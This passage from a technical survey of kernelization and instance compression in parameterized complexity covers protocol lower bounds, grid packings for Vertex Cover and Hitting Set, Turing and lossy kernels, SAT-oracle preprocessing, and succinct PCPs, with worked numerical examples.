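under the standard assumption. The theorem leaves room for smaller savings, such as a factor of $\log n$. It needs some assumption, because if P = NP, Alice can solve the formula herself and send nothing.

Any kernelization algorithm gives a protocol with a single question. Alice computes the kernel and sends it to Bob, who solves it and replies with one bit. The number of bits Alice sends is the size of the kernel. A compression also gives such a protocol, since Bob can solve instances of any problem. A lower bound for protocols is therefore a lower bound for kernels and compressions. Dell and van Melkebeek also use the protocol lower bound to derive a bound on the length of proofs that a checker can test by reading a few random places.

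The theorem covers strategies that no kernelization algorithm could use. In one of Lipton's examples, Alice sends the clauses one at a time and asks Bob after each whether only polynomially many assignments satisfy the clauses he has seen. Once so few remain, he sends her those assignments, and she tests them on the remaining clauses. But for some formulas, the number of assignments stays too large until she has sent every clause.

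Splitting the formula into many small questions doesn't help either. If Alice asks at most $O(n^b)$ questions of at most $O(n^c)$ bits each, then $b+c$ must be at least $d$.

### Why Bob's free replies do not help

The proof extends the counting argument for OR-distillations. Suppose Alice has a list of $t$ formulas and follows a protocol in which she sends Bob at most $m$ bits and learns whether at least one formula is satisfiable. A transcript is the record of all messages in both directions. Bob sees only Alice's bits, so they determine his replies and thus the whole transcript. There are therefore fewer than $2^{m+1}$ possible transcripts, however long Bob's replies are.

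Transcripts can replace the short outputs in the earlier proof. If $t$ is polynomial in the length of the formulas and $m$ is at most $C\,t\log t$ for a constant $C$, polynomially many transcripts again cover all unsatisfiable formulas of a given length and serve as the advice.

The certificate for an unsatisfiable formula is again a list of $t$ formulas that contains it. The checker plays Alice's part on this list and reads Bob's replies from one of the transcripts in the advice, so it doesn't need Bob's computing power. It accepts if Alice's messages match the transcript and she concludes that no formula on the list is satisfiable.

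To prove a lower bound for a particular problem, it is therefore enough to pack $t$ instances into one so small that the supposed protocol would use fewer than $t$ bits.

### Ten thousand instances on a grid

Placing $t$ graphs side by side multiplies the number of vertices by $t$. In *Kernelization of Packing Problems*, Dell and Marx (2018) found a simple way to combine the graphs for Vertex Cover that multiplies the number of vertices by only about $\sqrt t$.

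They start from Multicolored Biclique, a problem on bipartite graphs. Each side of the graph consists of $r$ blocks of vertices, and we must choose one vertex from every block so that every chosen vertex on the left is adjacent to every chosen vertex on the right. For example, each block on the left could be a client program, each block on the right a server program, and the vertices in a block the versions of that program. If edges join compatible versions, we are looking for one version of each program such that every client works with every server.

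This problem is NP-complete, because we can translate Clique into it. To look for a clique of $r$ vertices in a graph, we put a copy of every vertex into every block. The vertex picked from the $i$-th block on each side represents the $i$-th vertex of the clique. Between these two blocks, we join only copies of the same vertex, so both picks must be the same. Between blocks with different numbers, we join copies of neighbours.

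Suppose we have $t=10{,}000$ instances, each with five blocks of ten vertices on each side, so each side has $n=50$ vertices. We create 100 left groups and 100 right groups of 50 vertices each. Pairing each left group with each right group gives $100\cdot100=10{,}000$ pairs, one for each instance.

1. For each instance, draw its edges between the left group and the right group of its pair.
2. Within each group, join every two vertices that belong to different blocks.
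3. Draw no edges between two left groups or between two right groups.

A hundred instances share each group without interfering with one another, because the edges within a group are the same for all of them. This is why the instances have to be bipartite.

The resulting graph has a clique of ten vertices exactly when the answer to at least one instance is yes. A solution to any instance is such a clique. Conversely, a clique can include vertices from only one left group and one right group, and at most one vertex from each block. A ten-vertex clique therefore has one vertex from each of the ten blocks, and all its edges between left and right come from the same instance.

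In the complement graph, this clique becomes an independent set and the other vertices form a vertex cover. The complement therefore has a vertex cover of size 9,990 exactly when at least one of the 10,000 instances has the answer yes. The complement has only 10,000 vertices, while the instances placed side by side would have a million.

In general, the graph has $N=2n\sqrt t$ vertices. A kernel of $N^{2-\varepsilon}$ bits would have

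$$(2n\sqrt t)^{2-\varepsilon}=(2n)^{2-\varepsilon}\,t^{\,1-\varepsilon/2}$$

bits, which is less than $t$ if the list is long enough. This would give an OR-distillation, so no such kernel exists under the standard assumption. Since the cover size $k$ is at most $N$, a kernel of $O(k^{2-\varepsilon})$ bits is impossible too.

With $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, the kernel for the 10,000 instances would have a million bits, or 100 bits per instance, which is not yet a contradiction. For $10^{12}$ instances of the same size, it would have only one bit per instance, and for $10^{16}$ only a tenth of a bit.

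The argument fails at $\varepsilon=0$, because $N^2=4n^2t$ grows as fast as the list of instances. Each instance takes $50\cdot50=2{,}500$ bits to describe, one for each possible edge, so all 10,000 take 25 million bits. The grid has $5{,}000\cdot5{,}000=25$ million pairs of a left and a right vertex, so the instances use every pair.

Dell uses Drucker's theorem to show that the bound also holds for randomized kernelization algorithms, even those that can err in both directions, as long as the two error probabilities add up to less than some constant below 1.

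### The original packing

Dell and van Melkebeek's own proof doesn't require bipartite instances, but it uses some number theory. They arrange the vertices in an array with $p$ rows, for a prime $p$, and at most $p$ columns. Each instance gets the points of a line $y=ax+b$ modulo $p$, so it has one point in every column. Two points determine a line, so no two instances share a pair of points, and the array has room for $p^2$ instances. To hold a formula, they later replace each point with three vertices, one for each literal of a clause.

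However, edges from three different lines can form a triangle, and such triangles could combine into a clique that belongs to no instance. Suppose a triangle has one point in each of three consecutive columns. Let $a_1$ be the slope of the line from the first point to the second, $a_3$ the slope from the second to the third, and $a_2$ the slope from the first directly to the third. The direct route rises by $2a_2$ and the other by $a_1+a_3$, so

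$$2a_2=a_1+a_3.$$

The three slopes are therefore evenly spaced. Dell and van Melkebeek exclude unwanted triangles by allowing only slopes from a set in which no three different numbers are evenly spaced. Such sets can contain $p^{1-o(1)}$ of the $p$ possible slopes, so this restriction requires very little extra space.

### Few vertices, many bits

The quadratic lower bound is consistent with the Nemhauser–Trotter kernel, because that kernel's $2k$ vertices can have close to $2k^2$ edges. For $k=40$, the 80 vertices form 3,160 pairs, and any encoding of the kernel must specify which pairs are edges. In the graph built from the grid, $k$ is 9,990, so the guaranteed bound of 19,980 vertices is more than the graph has to begin with.

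A lower bound on a kernel's size in bits also gives a lower bound on its number of edges. Each edge can be encoded in $O(\log k)$ bits by naming its endpoints, so a kernel with $O(k^{2-\varepsilon})$ edges would take fewer bits than the bound allows. The same bound implies only that the number of vertices can't be substantially below $k$.

For $d$-Hitting Set, the gap between the two measures is wider. The best possible size is about $k^d$ bits, but this barely constrains the number of elements. *Lossy Kernelization for (Implicit) Hitting Set Problems* (2023) gives $O(k^{d-1})$ elements as the known bound and calls finding a kernel with fewer a major open problem. *A Near-Linear Element-Kernel for d-Hitting Set* (2026) presents a randomized kernel with a nearly linear number of elements. This is compatible with the lower bound on bits because even 1,000 elements form about 166 million triples.

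In Point Line Cover, the task is to decide whether $k$ lines can cover $n$ given points in the plane. If a line contains more than $k$ of the points, every solution must include it, since any other line covers at most one of them. Applying this rule repeatedly leaves at most $k^2$ points. A lower bound of about $k^2$ bits is known, but it doesn't directly give a similar lower bound on the number of points, because nobody knows an efficient way to encode $n$ points in roughly $n$ bits.

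*Point Line Cover* (2013) gets around this with a protocol that relies on Bob's messages not being counted. The answer depends only on the order type of the points, which records for every three points whether they lie on a line and, if not, whether they run clockwise or anticlockwise. There are only $2^{O(n\log n)}$ order types for $n$ points. Bob can list them all and find Alice's by binary search, with Alice answering each question in one bit. After $O(n\log n)$ bits he knows the order type and tells her how many lines she needs. A kernel with $O(k^{2-\varepsilon})$ points would therefore give a protocol that uses too few bits, so the simple rule is essentially optimal.

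### Hypergraphs and deletion problems

The grid also extends to $d$-Hitting Set, which is Vertex Cover on hypergraphs whose edges have $d$ vertices. We replace the two sides with $d$ classes of $t^{1/d}$ groups each, so choosing one group from each class selects one of $t$ instances. With $d=3$, 100 groups per class are enough for a million instances. The number of vertices grows only like $t^{1/d}$, so no kernel or protocol can have size $O(k^{d-\varepsilon})$, and the sunflower kernel has the best possible exponent.

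Dell and Marx's construction for $d=3$ packs formulas with three literals per clause. Each group in the first class has a vertex for every way to set three of the variables, and each group in the other two classes is a single vertex. For a million formulas with ten variables, each class has 100 groups, which makes $100\cdot960+200=96{,}200$ vertices. The problem is to find a clique of 122 vertices, meaning a set in which every three vertices form an edge. Such a clique must consist of 120 partial assignments that all agree, and so come from one full assignment, plus one vertex from each of the other classes. The groups containing these vertices determine a formula. A partial assignment forms an edge with the two single vertices only if it violates no clause of that formula, so the clique exists exactly when some formula is satisfiable. Taking the complement again gives an instance of Vertex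 Cover.

The theorem about formulas follows from the one about hypergraphs. We introduce a variable for every vertex and, for every edge, a clause requiring the cover to include at least one of the edge's vertices. With $O(n)$ extra variables, we can also limit the cover to at most $k$ vertices. This takes clauses of three literals, so the translation needs $d\ge3$. For $d=2$, Alice can decide satisfiability in polynomial time without help, but she still has to send about $n^2$ bits for Vertex Cover on ordinary graphs.

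Dell and van Melkebeek extend the quadratic bound to a large family of vertex-deletion problems. The result covers any property that passes from a graph to all its subgraphs and holds for infinitely many graphs but not all. No protocol that sends the solver only $O(k^{2-\varepsilon})$ bits can decide whether deleting $k$ vertices can leave a graph with such a property. These properties include having no cycles, being planar, and having no vertex of degree above some constant.

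For Feedback Vertex Set, the proof takes a Vertex Cover instance and, for every edge, adds a new vertex joined to both ends, forming a triangle. Every cycle in the new graph contains two vertices that were neighbours in the old one, so a vertex cover of the old graph hits every cycle. Conversely, any set that hits all the triangles becomes a vertex cover if we replace each new vertex in it with one of its neighbours. The solution size stays the same, so the quadratic bound carries over. A known kernel with at most $8k^2$ edges matches this bound.

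Packing problems ask for $k$ disjoint objects instead of $k$ vertices that hit everything. Dell and Marx show that finding $k$ disjoint sets of size $d\ge3$ has no kernel with $O(k^{d-\varepsilon})$ sets, which again matches the bound from the sunflower method. For packing copies of a small graph, the right exponent is often unclear. For paths with three edges, for instance, Dell and Marx give a kernel with $O(k^{2.5})$ edges, but the lower bound only excludes exponents below 2.

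### What it takes to consult a solver

With 1,000 variables and three literals per clause, a formula can take 1.33 billion bits, or about 166 megabytes. As the number of variables grows, no polynomial-time method of consulting Bob can reduce the exponent 3 in the worst case, even though he can solve any formula immediately. The same limit applies if a weaker solver replaces Bob, such as a person who can read only a small object, because Bob could conclude anything that solver could from Alice's messages.

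The limit comes from formulas with very many clauses. If a formula with 1,000 variables has only 4,300 clauses, Alice can identify each clause with a 31-bit number and send the whole formula in 133,300 bits. The theorem doesn't rule out her sending even fewer.

Giving Alice more time weakens the limit. *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* (2022) extends the theorem to an Alice who runs for time $T$. A protocol in which she sends $O(n^{d-\varepsilon})$ bits would imply that unsatisfiable formulas have certificates that a checker with advice can verify in roughly time $T$. This consequence is implausible if $T$ is only slightly more than polynomial, but unsurprising if $T$ is $2^n$, because Alice can then try every assignment without asking Bob.

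The game also assumes that Bob is honest. If he says that the formula is satisfiable, he can include a satisfying assignment, since his bits aren't counted, and Alice can check it because she has the whole formula. If he says that it is unsatisfiable, the standard assumption implies that he can't always send a short certificate, so in this game she has to trust him.

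## What is gained by many small instances, approximate answers or a stronger preprocessor

A kernelization algorithm must output a single small instance, preserve the exact answer and run in polynomial time. Researchers have relaxed each of these requirements. Some problems without a polynomial kernel can be compressed well under one relaxation but remain hard to compress under another.

### Many small instances

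A Turing kernel is a polynomial-time algorithm that solves an instance by asking an oracle about other instances of the same problem, each with size bounded by a function of the parameter. The game with Alice and Bob counted all the bits Alice sent, but a Turing kernel limits only the length of each question, and the algorithm may ask as many questions as it has time for.

Clique parameterized by the graph's maximum degree $\Delta$ is an example of how much this helps. It has no polynomial kernel, because placing many graphs side by side leaves the maximum degree unchanged. But a clique that contains a vertex $v$ consists of $v$ and some of its neighbours, so the algorithm can check, for each vertex, whether the graph induced by that vertex and its neighbours contains a clique of the required size. This gives $n$ instances with at most $\Delta+1$ vertices each.

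With $n=1{,}000{,}000$ and $\Delta=50$, each question involves at most 51 vertices, but there are a million questions. At one minute each, a person working without a break would need almost two years to answer them. The pieces also overlap. The whole graph has at most 25 million edges, but if it consists mostly of separate cliques of 51 vertices, almost every edge appears in 51 pieces. Together the pieces list well over a billion edges, so they take far longer to read than the original graph.

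The same idea works for Clique when the parameter is the vertex cover number. Since a clique contains at most one vertex outside a vertex cover $Z$, the algorithm makes one query for each outside vertex together with its neighbours in $Z$, and one for $Z$ alone. The proof that no polynomial kernel exists combines a huge number of graphs into one instance with a shared cover, and these queries separate them again.

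*Polynomial Turing Kernels for Clique with an Optimal Number of Queries* calls such an algorithm an OR kernel, because the answer to the original instance is yes exactly when at least one question has the answer yes. The questions do not depend on earlier replies, so many solvers can work on them in parallel. The paper mainly studies how many questions are necessary. Putting several neighbourhoods side by side in one question reduces the number somewhat.

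- If $\Delta<\log_2 n$, each vertex has fewer than $n$ sets of neighbours, so the algorithm can try them all and needs no oracle.
- Otherwise, it puts $\Delta^c$ neighbourhoods into each question, for any constant $c$. The questions still have size polynomial in $\Delta$, and there are only about $n/\Delta^c$ of them, which is at most $n/(\log_2 n)^c$.

In the example, batches of 50 give 20,000 questions with up to 2,550 vertices each. The amount to read stays the same.

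Under the standard assumption, no polynomial Turing kernel for this problem uses only $O(n^{1-\varepsilon})$ questions for any $\varepsilon>0$, where $n$ is now the length of the graph's description. If one did, we could place $t$ graphs side by side and determine whether any of them has the required clique by asking questions whose total length grows only like $t^{1-\varepsilon}$. The limit on merging instances into an OR rules this out.

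### Long paths and the conjecture about WK[1]

For $k$-Path, asking about neighbourhoods does not help, because a path can run through the whole graph. But Jansen (2014), in *Turing Kernelization for Finding Long Paths and Cycles in Restricted Graph Classes*, found polynomial Turing kernels for planar graphs, graphs of bounded degree and two other classes, none of which allows an ordinary polynomial kernel. Jansen, Pilipczuk and Wrochna (2017), in *Turing Kernelization for Finding Long Paths in Graph Classes*, extended the result to all graphs that exclude a fixed graph $H$ as a topological minor, meaning they contain no copy of $H$, even with edges replaced by paths.

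Their proof shows that if such a graph has no path of length $k$, it can be split so that the algorithm can safely simplify one side after consulting the oracle. The algorithm decides what to delete based on the oracle's replies, so its questions to the oracle can't all be written down in advance, unlike the questions about neighbourhoods. Jansen and colleagues described whether $k$-Path has a polynomial Turing kernel on arbitrary graphs as one of the main open problems in the area.

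The usual composition argument can't settle such questions. If an instance combines $t$ graphs, a Turing kernel may make $t$ separate queries, so their total length grows with $t$ and no contradiction follows. In *Hierarchies of Inefficient Kernelizability*, Hermelin, Kratsch and colleagues (2011) therefore looked for the kind of evidence that NP-completeness provides. If a polynomial parameter transformation reduces one problem to another, a polynomial Turing kernel for the second gives one for the first. So if the first seems unlikely to have such a kernel, the second seems at least as unlikely to have one.

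One suitable problem is finding a clique of $k$ vertices with $k\log n$ as the parameter, which is roughly the number of bits needed to name $k$ vertices. The class WK[1] contains every problem with a polynomial parameter transformation to this one. A problem is WK[1]-hard if every problem in the class has such a transformation to it, and WK[1]-complete if it also belongs to the class.

If the task is to find a clique of 50 vertices in a graph of a million, the parameter is about 1,000. A Turing kernel of quadratic size would have to solve the problem by asking questions of about a million bits each, which is enough to describe a graph of some 1,400 vertices. But in this version a vertex can have 999,999 neighbours, so splitting the graph into neighbourhoods doesn't help.

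Hermelin and colleagues conjecture that no WK[1]-hard problem has a polynomial Turing kernel. Set Cover parameterized by universe size is WK[1]-complete, and satisfiability parameterized by the number of variables is WK[1]-hard, so a polynomial Turing kernel for either would give one for every problem in WK[1]. WK[1]-hardness is weaker evidence against a polynomial Turing kernel than the existing theorems provide against ordinary polynomial kernels, because nobody has derived the conjecture from the standard assumption. In 2021, *Polynomial Turing Kernels for Clique* still listed finding a way to derive it among the central open problems.

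The conjecture has no consequences for $k$-Path so far. The problem belongs to WK[1], but Hermelin and colleagues did not know whether it is WK[1]-hard. They proved WK[1]-hardness for a variant in which every vertex has one of $k$ colours and the path must contain exactly one vertex of each colour.

### Approximate answers

If a kernel is still too hard to solve exactly, one may have to settle for a solution that is, say, ten percent larger than necessary. The ordinary definition of a kernel doesn't ensure that such a solution is useful for the original instance. *Lossy Kernelization* (Lokshtanov, Panolan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a definition that covers approximate solutions.

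For a number $\alpha\ge1$, an $\alpha$-approximate kernel, or lossy kernel, consists of two polynomial-time algorithms. The reduction algorithm turns an instance $I$ into an instance $I'$ of size bounded by a function of the parameter. The solution-lifting algorithm turns any solution $s'$ of $I'$ into a solution $s$ of $I$. For a minimisation problem, they must satisfy

$$\frac{|s|}{\mathrm{OPT}(I)}\le\alpha\cdot\frac{|s'|}{\mathrm{OPT}(I')},$$

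where OPT is the size of the smallest solution. With $\alpha=1.5$, a solution of the small instance that is 10 percent above the optimum becomes a solution of the original that is at most 65 percent above it. If the parameter $k$ is the allowed solution size, every solution with more than $k$ elements counts as having size $k+1$, since all of them are equally unacceptable.

The definition allows the lifting algorithm to use the original instance. As a result, Vertex Cover has a 2-approximate kernel of constant size. The reduction algorithm outputs a fixed tiny graph, and the lifting algorithm does not use it. Instead, it computes a cover from the original graph by picking disjoint edges until no more can be added and taking both endpoints of each. This cover is at most twice as large as necessary. In general, a problem has an $\alpha$-approximate kernel of constant size exactly when a polynomial-time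 algorithm can approximate it within a factor of $\alpha$.

Lossy kernels are thus interesting for approximation factors that polynomial-time algorithms can't reach alone. For Vertex Cover and $\alpha$ between 1 and 2, an earlier result by Michael Fellows and colleagues gives a lossy kernel with at most $2(2-\alpha)k$ vertices. With $k=40$ and $\alpha=1.5$, the bound is 40 vertices, compared with 80 for the exact kernel.

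### Connecting the cover

The gain is much larger for Connected Vertex Cover, in which the chosen vertices must also form a connected graph. This problem has an exact kernel with at most $2^k$ vertices but, under the standard assumption, no exact kernel of polynomial size. It is also WK[1]-complete, so it presumably has no polynomial Turing kernel either. Lokshtanov and colleagues nevertheless found a polynomial lossy kernel for every $\alpha>1$.

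As in Buss's rules, every vertex of degree above $k$, which we call a hub, must belong to any cover of size at most $k$. Here we can't put a hub in the cover and delete it from the graph, because the rest of the solution may have to connect to it. If a vertex's neighbours are all hubs, the hubs already cover its edges, so a solution needs it only to connect hubs with one another. We call such vertices connectors. They are the obstacle to an exact kernel, since there may be a different connector for each of the $2^k$ sets of hubs.

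The lossy kernel gets rid of the connectors with many neighbours by taking them into the solution, whether or not they are needed. Let

$$d=\left\lceil\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\right\rceil,$$

which is the smallest whole number with $d/(d-1)\le\alpha$. The algorithm applies two rules as often as possible.

1. If a connector has $D\ge d$ neighbours, merge it and its neighbours into one new vertex $w$, attach $k$ leaves to $w$ to force it into every small solution, and lower $k$ by $D-1$.
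2. If a vertex has more than $k$ false twins (vertices with exactly the same neighbours that are not adjacent to it), delete it.

The second rule loses nothing because a solution of size at most $k$ leaves out at least one of the twins, which can take the place of the deleted vertex.

To see what the first rule costs, suppose the original graph has a solution of size at most $k$. It contains all $D$ hubs, and replacing them with $w$ makes it at least $D-1$ vertices smaller. The optimum therefore falls by at least $D-1$. To lift a solution $s'$ of the new graph, the algorithm replaces $w$ with the connector and its $D$ neighbours, which adds $D$ vertices. The new ratio is then at most

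$$\frac{|s'|+D}{\mathrm{OPT}(I')+D-1}\le\max\left(\frac{|s'|}{\mathrm{OPT}(I')},\ \frac{D}{D-1}\right).$$

The last fraction is at most $\alpha$. The right-hand side is a maximum, so applying the rule repeatedly does not multiply the losses.

Suppose $k=40$ and $\alpha=1.5$, so $d=3$. Each remaining connector has one or two hubs as neighbours. There are 820 ways to choose one or two of at most 40 hubs, and at most 41 connectors share each choice, so at most 33,620 connectors remain. The hubs and the other vertices add at most $40+2\cdot40^2=3{,}240$. The lossy kernel therefore has at most 36,860 vertices, while the guarantee for the exact kernel is about a trillion. If more vertices than this remain after the reduction, there is no solution of size 40.

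In general, the kernel has $O(k^d+k^2)$ vertices. This bound grows quickly as the approximation ratio $\alpha$ approaches 1. For $\alpha=1.1$, $d$ is 11, and $k^{11}$ exceeds $2^k$ until $k$ reaches about 67. *Revisiting Connected Vertex Cover* (2017) extends the lossy kernel to parameters other than the solution size.

### Where approximation does not help

For some problems, allowing approximate solutions still does not make a polynomial kernel possible. Under the standard assumption, Longest Path parameterized by path length has no polynomial $\alpha$-approximate kernel for any constant $\alpha$, and neither does Set Cover parameterized by universe size.

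For Longest Path, Lokshtanov and colleagues translate each satisfiable formula into a graph with a long path, and each unsatisfiable one into a graph whose longest path is shorter by more than a factor of $\alpha$. They then take the disjoint union of many such graphs, which preserves the gap because a path stays within one of them. A lossy kernel would lose at most a factor of $\alpha$ in path length, so its short output would still determine whether any of the formulas was satisfiable.

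Long-path problems do have polynomial-size kernels for larger parameters, such as vertex cover number, even when the task is to list every path. In *Polynomial-Size Enumeration Kernelizations for Long Path Enumeration*, Komusiewicz, Majumdar and Sommer (2025) reduce a graph whose smallest vertex cover has $c$ vertices to a kernel with $O(c^2)$ vertices. A solution-lifting algorithm then recovers all paths on $k$ vertices in the original graph from those in the kernel, without loss of precision.

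Two paths are equivalent if the same cover vertices occupy the same positions in both, even if the vertices between them differ. For each equivalence class, the lifting algorithm uses one representative in the kernel to list the equivalent paths that pass through deleted vertices, so that it outputs every path exactly once.

The lifting algorithm may spend only polynomial time between one path and the next. Petr Golovach and colleagues had noticed that without this restriction, it could find all the paths from scratch, and a kernel of constant size would suffice. Komusiewicz and colleagues also get kernels with a cubic number of vertices for two other parameters, one of them the distance to a clique. For the path length $k$ itself, the lower bound for ordinary kernels also rules out this kind of kernel.

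### Preprocessing with a SAT solver

SAT solvers, which are programs that decide satisfiability, handle many large formulas quickly in practice. Molter and Zehavi therefore studied polynomial-time kernelization algorithms that can consult an oracle for an NP-complete problem. They call the output a P<sup>NP</sup>-kernel.

For a problem in NP, this definition is trivial, because the algorithm can translate the instance into a formula, call the solver and output a fixed tiny yes-instance or no-instance to match the answer. The definition matters for problems higher in the polynomial hierarchy, which presumably can't be solved with a polynomial number of calls to the solver.

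The standard example asks whether we can set some variables $X$ so that a formula is true for every setting of the other variables $Y$. For instance, $X$ might describe the design of a device and $Y$ the conditions it may meet. The formula is an OR of terms, each of which is an AND of variables or their negations, as in

$$(x_1\wedge\neg x_2\wedge y_1)\ \vee\ (\neg y_1\wedge y_2)\ \vee\ (y_3\wedge\neg y_4).$$

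We begin with the terms that contain a variable from $X$, then repeatedly add any term that shares a variable with one already selected. In the example, this selects the first two terms. The other terms share no variables with the selected ones, so we can write the formula as $\varphi_1\vee\varphi_2$, where $\varphi_2$ contains only variables from $Y$.

The algorithm uses the solver to check whether some setting makes $\varphi_2$ false. If there is none, the whole formula is always true and the answer is yes. If there is one, the variables of $\varphi_2$ can take those values whatever happens in $\varphi_1$, so the answer depends on $\varphi_1$ alone and the algorithm outputs $\varphi_1$. In the example it drops the third term. The kernel's size is polynomial in the number of variable occurrences in $\varphi_1$, even if $\varphi_2$ has millions of terms.

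With the total number of variables as the parameter, the solver no longer helps enough. Molter and Zehavi show that there is no polynomial P<sup>NP</sup>-kernel unless

$$\Pi_2^p\subseteq\Sigma_2^p/\mathrm{poly}.$$

Here $\Sigma_2^p$ is the class on the hierarchy's second level that contains this problem, and $\Pi_2^p$ contains the complements of the problems in $\Sigma_2^p$. Assuming that this inclusion fails is the standard assumption, that coNP is not contained in NP/poly, moved up one level. It is at least as strong as the standard assumption, because the inclusion would hold if coNP were contained in NP/poly.

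The proof adds selector variables to $X$, so a million formulas with 50 variables each become one formula with 70. The counting argument for OR-distillations then works as before, except that the checker needs a SAT solver to rerun the preprocessing, which is why the conclusion concerns $\Sigma_2^p$ instead of NP.

Molter and Zehavi also give a kernel for their variant of Vertex Cover, in which deleting $h$ vertices must leave no clique of size $q$. They use the solver to find and delete every vertex that belongs to no clique of size $q$, which leaves at most $q$ vertices for each such clique. This example is less impressive than it looks. If the graph has no more of these cliques than vertices, the solver can list them all and then decide whether $h$ deletions hit every one. If it has more, the graph is already small compared with the parameter, which includes the number of cliques. It is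 open whether $h+q$ alone is enough for a polynomial P<sup>NP</sup>-kernel.

### What is left to read and what to trust

Suppose a limited checker wants to know whether the graph with a million vertices and maximum degree 50 contains a clique of 40 vertices. The checker can verify a yes by taking one piece of 51 vertices and comparing it with at most 2,550 entries in the original lists of neighbours. To accept a no, it has to go through all million pieces or trust whoever did. Spot checks are only weak evidence for a no. If the graph has exactly one such clique, only the neighbourhoods of its 40 members contain it, so a random sample of 1,000 pieces would include one of them about 4 percent of the time.

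When the questions depend on earlier replies, as in the Turing kernels for $k$-Path, the checker also has to trust the order of the questions and replies. One wrong reply can lead the algorithm to delete part of the only long path, and every later question is then about the wrong graph.

A lossy kernel leaves a single instance to read. A simple program can check the lifted solution on the original graph, just as it can check a cover extended from an ordinary kernel. Claims that no better solution exists are less secure and less precise. For example, if the lossy kernel for Connected Vertex Cover is used with $k=40$ and $\alpha=1.5$, and even an optimal solution of the small graph lifts to one with more than 40 vertices, this shows only that a solution for the original graph needs at least 28 vertices, because $41/1.5$ is a little over 27. It doesn't show whether 40 are enough, and the bound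 of 28 depends on the reduction being correct and the small solution being optimal.

When a SAT solver does the preprocessing, the kernel may give a checker almost nothing with which to verify the result. If the solver finds values that make $\varphi_2$ false, anyone can substitute them into the formula and confirm that dropping $\varphi_2$ was justified. But if the solver reports that no such values exist, the kernel is a fixed tiny yes-instance that contains no trace of the original formula. The checker must then trust the solver, unless the solver also supplies a proof.

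## Short certificates, checkable proofs and interactive proofs for large instances

A checker who gets a proof along with an answer does not have to trust the solver. How much reading this saves depends on the length of the instance, the length of the certificate, and how much the checker must read to confirm the certificate.

For a formula with 100 variables and a million clauses, a satisfying assignment is a certificate of 100 bits. But checking it requires reading all million clauses, because a single violated clause makes the assignment wrong, and a small random sample would probably miss that clause.

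### Yes and no on a small kernel

A kernel can also reduce how much a checker has to read. For Vertex Cover with $k=20$, Buss's rules leave at most 400 edges. To confirm a yes answer for the kernel, a checker verifies that each edge touches one of the 20 vertices in the proposed cover, which a person could do by hand.

A no answer is harder to confirm. The search tree that branches on the endpoints of an edge can serve as a proof, since every branch ends with an edge that none of its 20 chosen vertices touches. But the checker has to look at every leaf, and there may be as many as $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$. At ten seconds per leaf, a tree of that size would take about four months to check without a break. Better branching rules give much smaller trees, but their size still grows exponentially with $k$.

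Some kernels have short proofs of a no answer, such as 21 disjoint edges. More generally, we can give each edge a weight so that the weights at every vertex add up to at most 1. Every cover then has at least as many vertices as the total weight. In a triangle, a weight of ½ on each edge gives a total of 1.5, which proves that one vertex can't cover it. But if four vertices are all joined to one another, the total weight is at most 2, although every cover needs three vertices. Under the standard assumption, no kind of certificate of length polynomial in $k$ works for every kernel with a no answer.

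### Proofs that a verifier can test in a few places

If every assignment to an unsatisfiable formula with 100 variables violates at least one percent of its clauses, then a random sample of about 8,300 clauses is almost surely unsatisfiable too. *Why we couldn't prove SETH hardness of the Closest Vector Problem* describes this kind of sampling as an easy case of compression. In general, an unsatisfiable formula may have assignments that violate a much smaller fraction of its clauses.

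A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP) gives a similar guarantee by writing the proof in a special format. The verifier runs in polynomial time and, unlike a limited checker, has the whole instance. It uses the instance and some coin tosses to choose a few positions in the proof, reads the bits there, and accepts or rejects.

- For a yes-instance, some proof makes the verifier accept every time.
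- For a no-instance, the verifier rejects every supposed proof with probability at least ½.

Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false proof to less than one in a million. By the PCP theorem, from the early 1990s, every problem in NP has polynomial-length PCPs whose verifiers read only a constant number of bits.

The constructions use polynomials to spread errors out. For example, we can take the polynomial modulo 101 of degree at most 3 that passes through four numbers, and replace those numbers with the polynomial's values at all 101 points. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than three points, so changing one of the four numbers changes at least 98 of the 101 values.

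A PCP reduces how much of the proof the verifier has to read, but the verifier still reads the entire instance. The proof's length is polynomial in the length of the whole formula, whereas a succinct PCP would have length polynomial in the number of variables, regardless of the number of clauses.

If a problem in NP has a polynomial kernel, its yes-instances have probabilistically checkable proofs (PCPs) of length polynomial in the parameter $k$. For Vertex Cover, the prover writes an ordinary PCP for the kernel. The verifier computes the kernel from the original graph and then tests the proof.

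### Why satisfiability has no succinct PCP

Fortnow and Santhanam proved that satisfiability has no succinct PCP under the standard assumption, by showing that one would give a compression.

Suppose every satisfiable formula with $n$ variables had a PCP of $\ell$ bits, where $\ell$ is polynomial in $n$, and the verifier read only a constant number $q$ of these bits. For a given formula, each outcome of the verifier's coin tosses determines a test, which consists of $q$ positions and a list of the answers that the verifier accepts there. The compression algorithm outputs $\ell+20$ random tests, and the new question is whether some string of $\ell$ bits passes them all.

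If the formula is satisfiable, its PCP passes every test. If it is unsatisfiable, any particular string passes one random test with probability at most ½, and all of them with probability at most $2^{-(\ell+20)}$. There are $2^\ell$ possible strings, so the probability that at least one of them passes all the tests is at most

$$2^\ell\cdot 2^{-(\ell+20)}=2^{-20}.$$

The last step is a union bound, which adds up the probabilities for all the strings.

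Suppose $n=100$, the PCP has $n^2=10{,}000$ bits, and each test reads three of them. The algorithm would then output 10,020 tests. Writing down each test takes 50 bits, 42 for the three positions and eight for the accepted answers. The output would therefore be 501,000 bits long, whether the formula had a million clauses or a billion.

This compression can turn a no-instance into a yes-instance but never the reverse. Fortnow and Santhanam's theorem on merging formulas into a short OR allows for errors of this kind, so a succinct PCP would contradict the standard assumption. If the verifier occasionally rejects a correct proof, the compression can err in both directions, and Drucker's theorem covers two-sided errors.

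Bronfman and Rothblum explain in *PCPs and Instance Compression from a Cryptographic Lens* that the tests can also be written as a formula. Each bit of the proof becomes a variable, and each test becomes at most $2^q$ clauses. Conversely, a compression of satisfiability to a problem in NP would give a succinct PCP, because the prover could write an ordinary PCP for the compressed instance.

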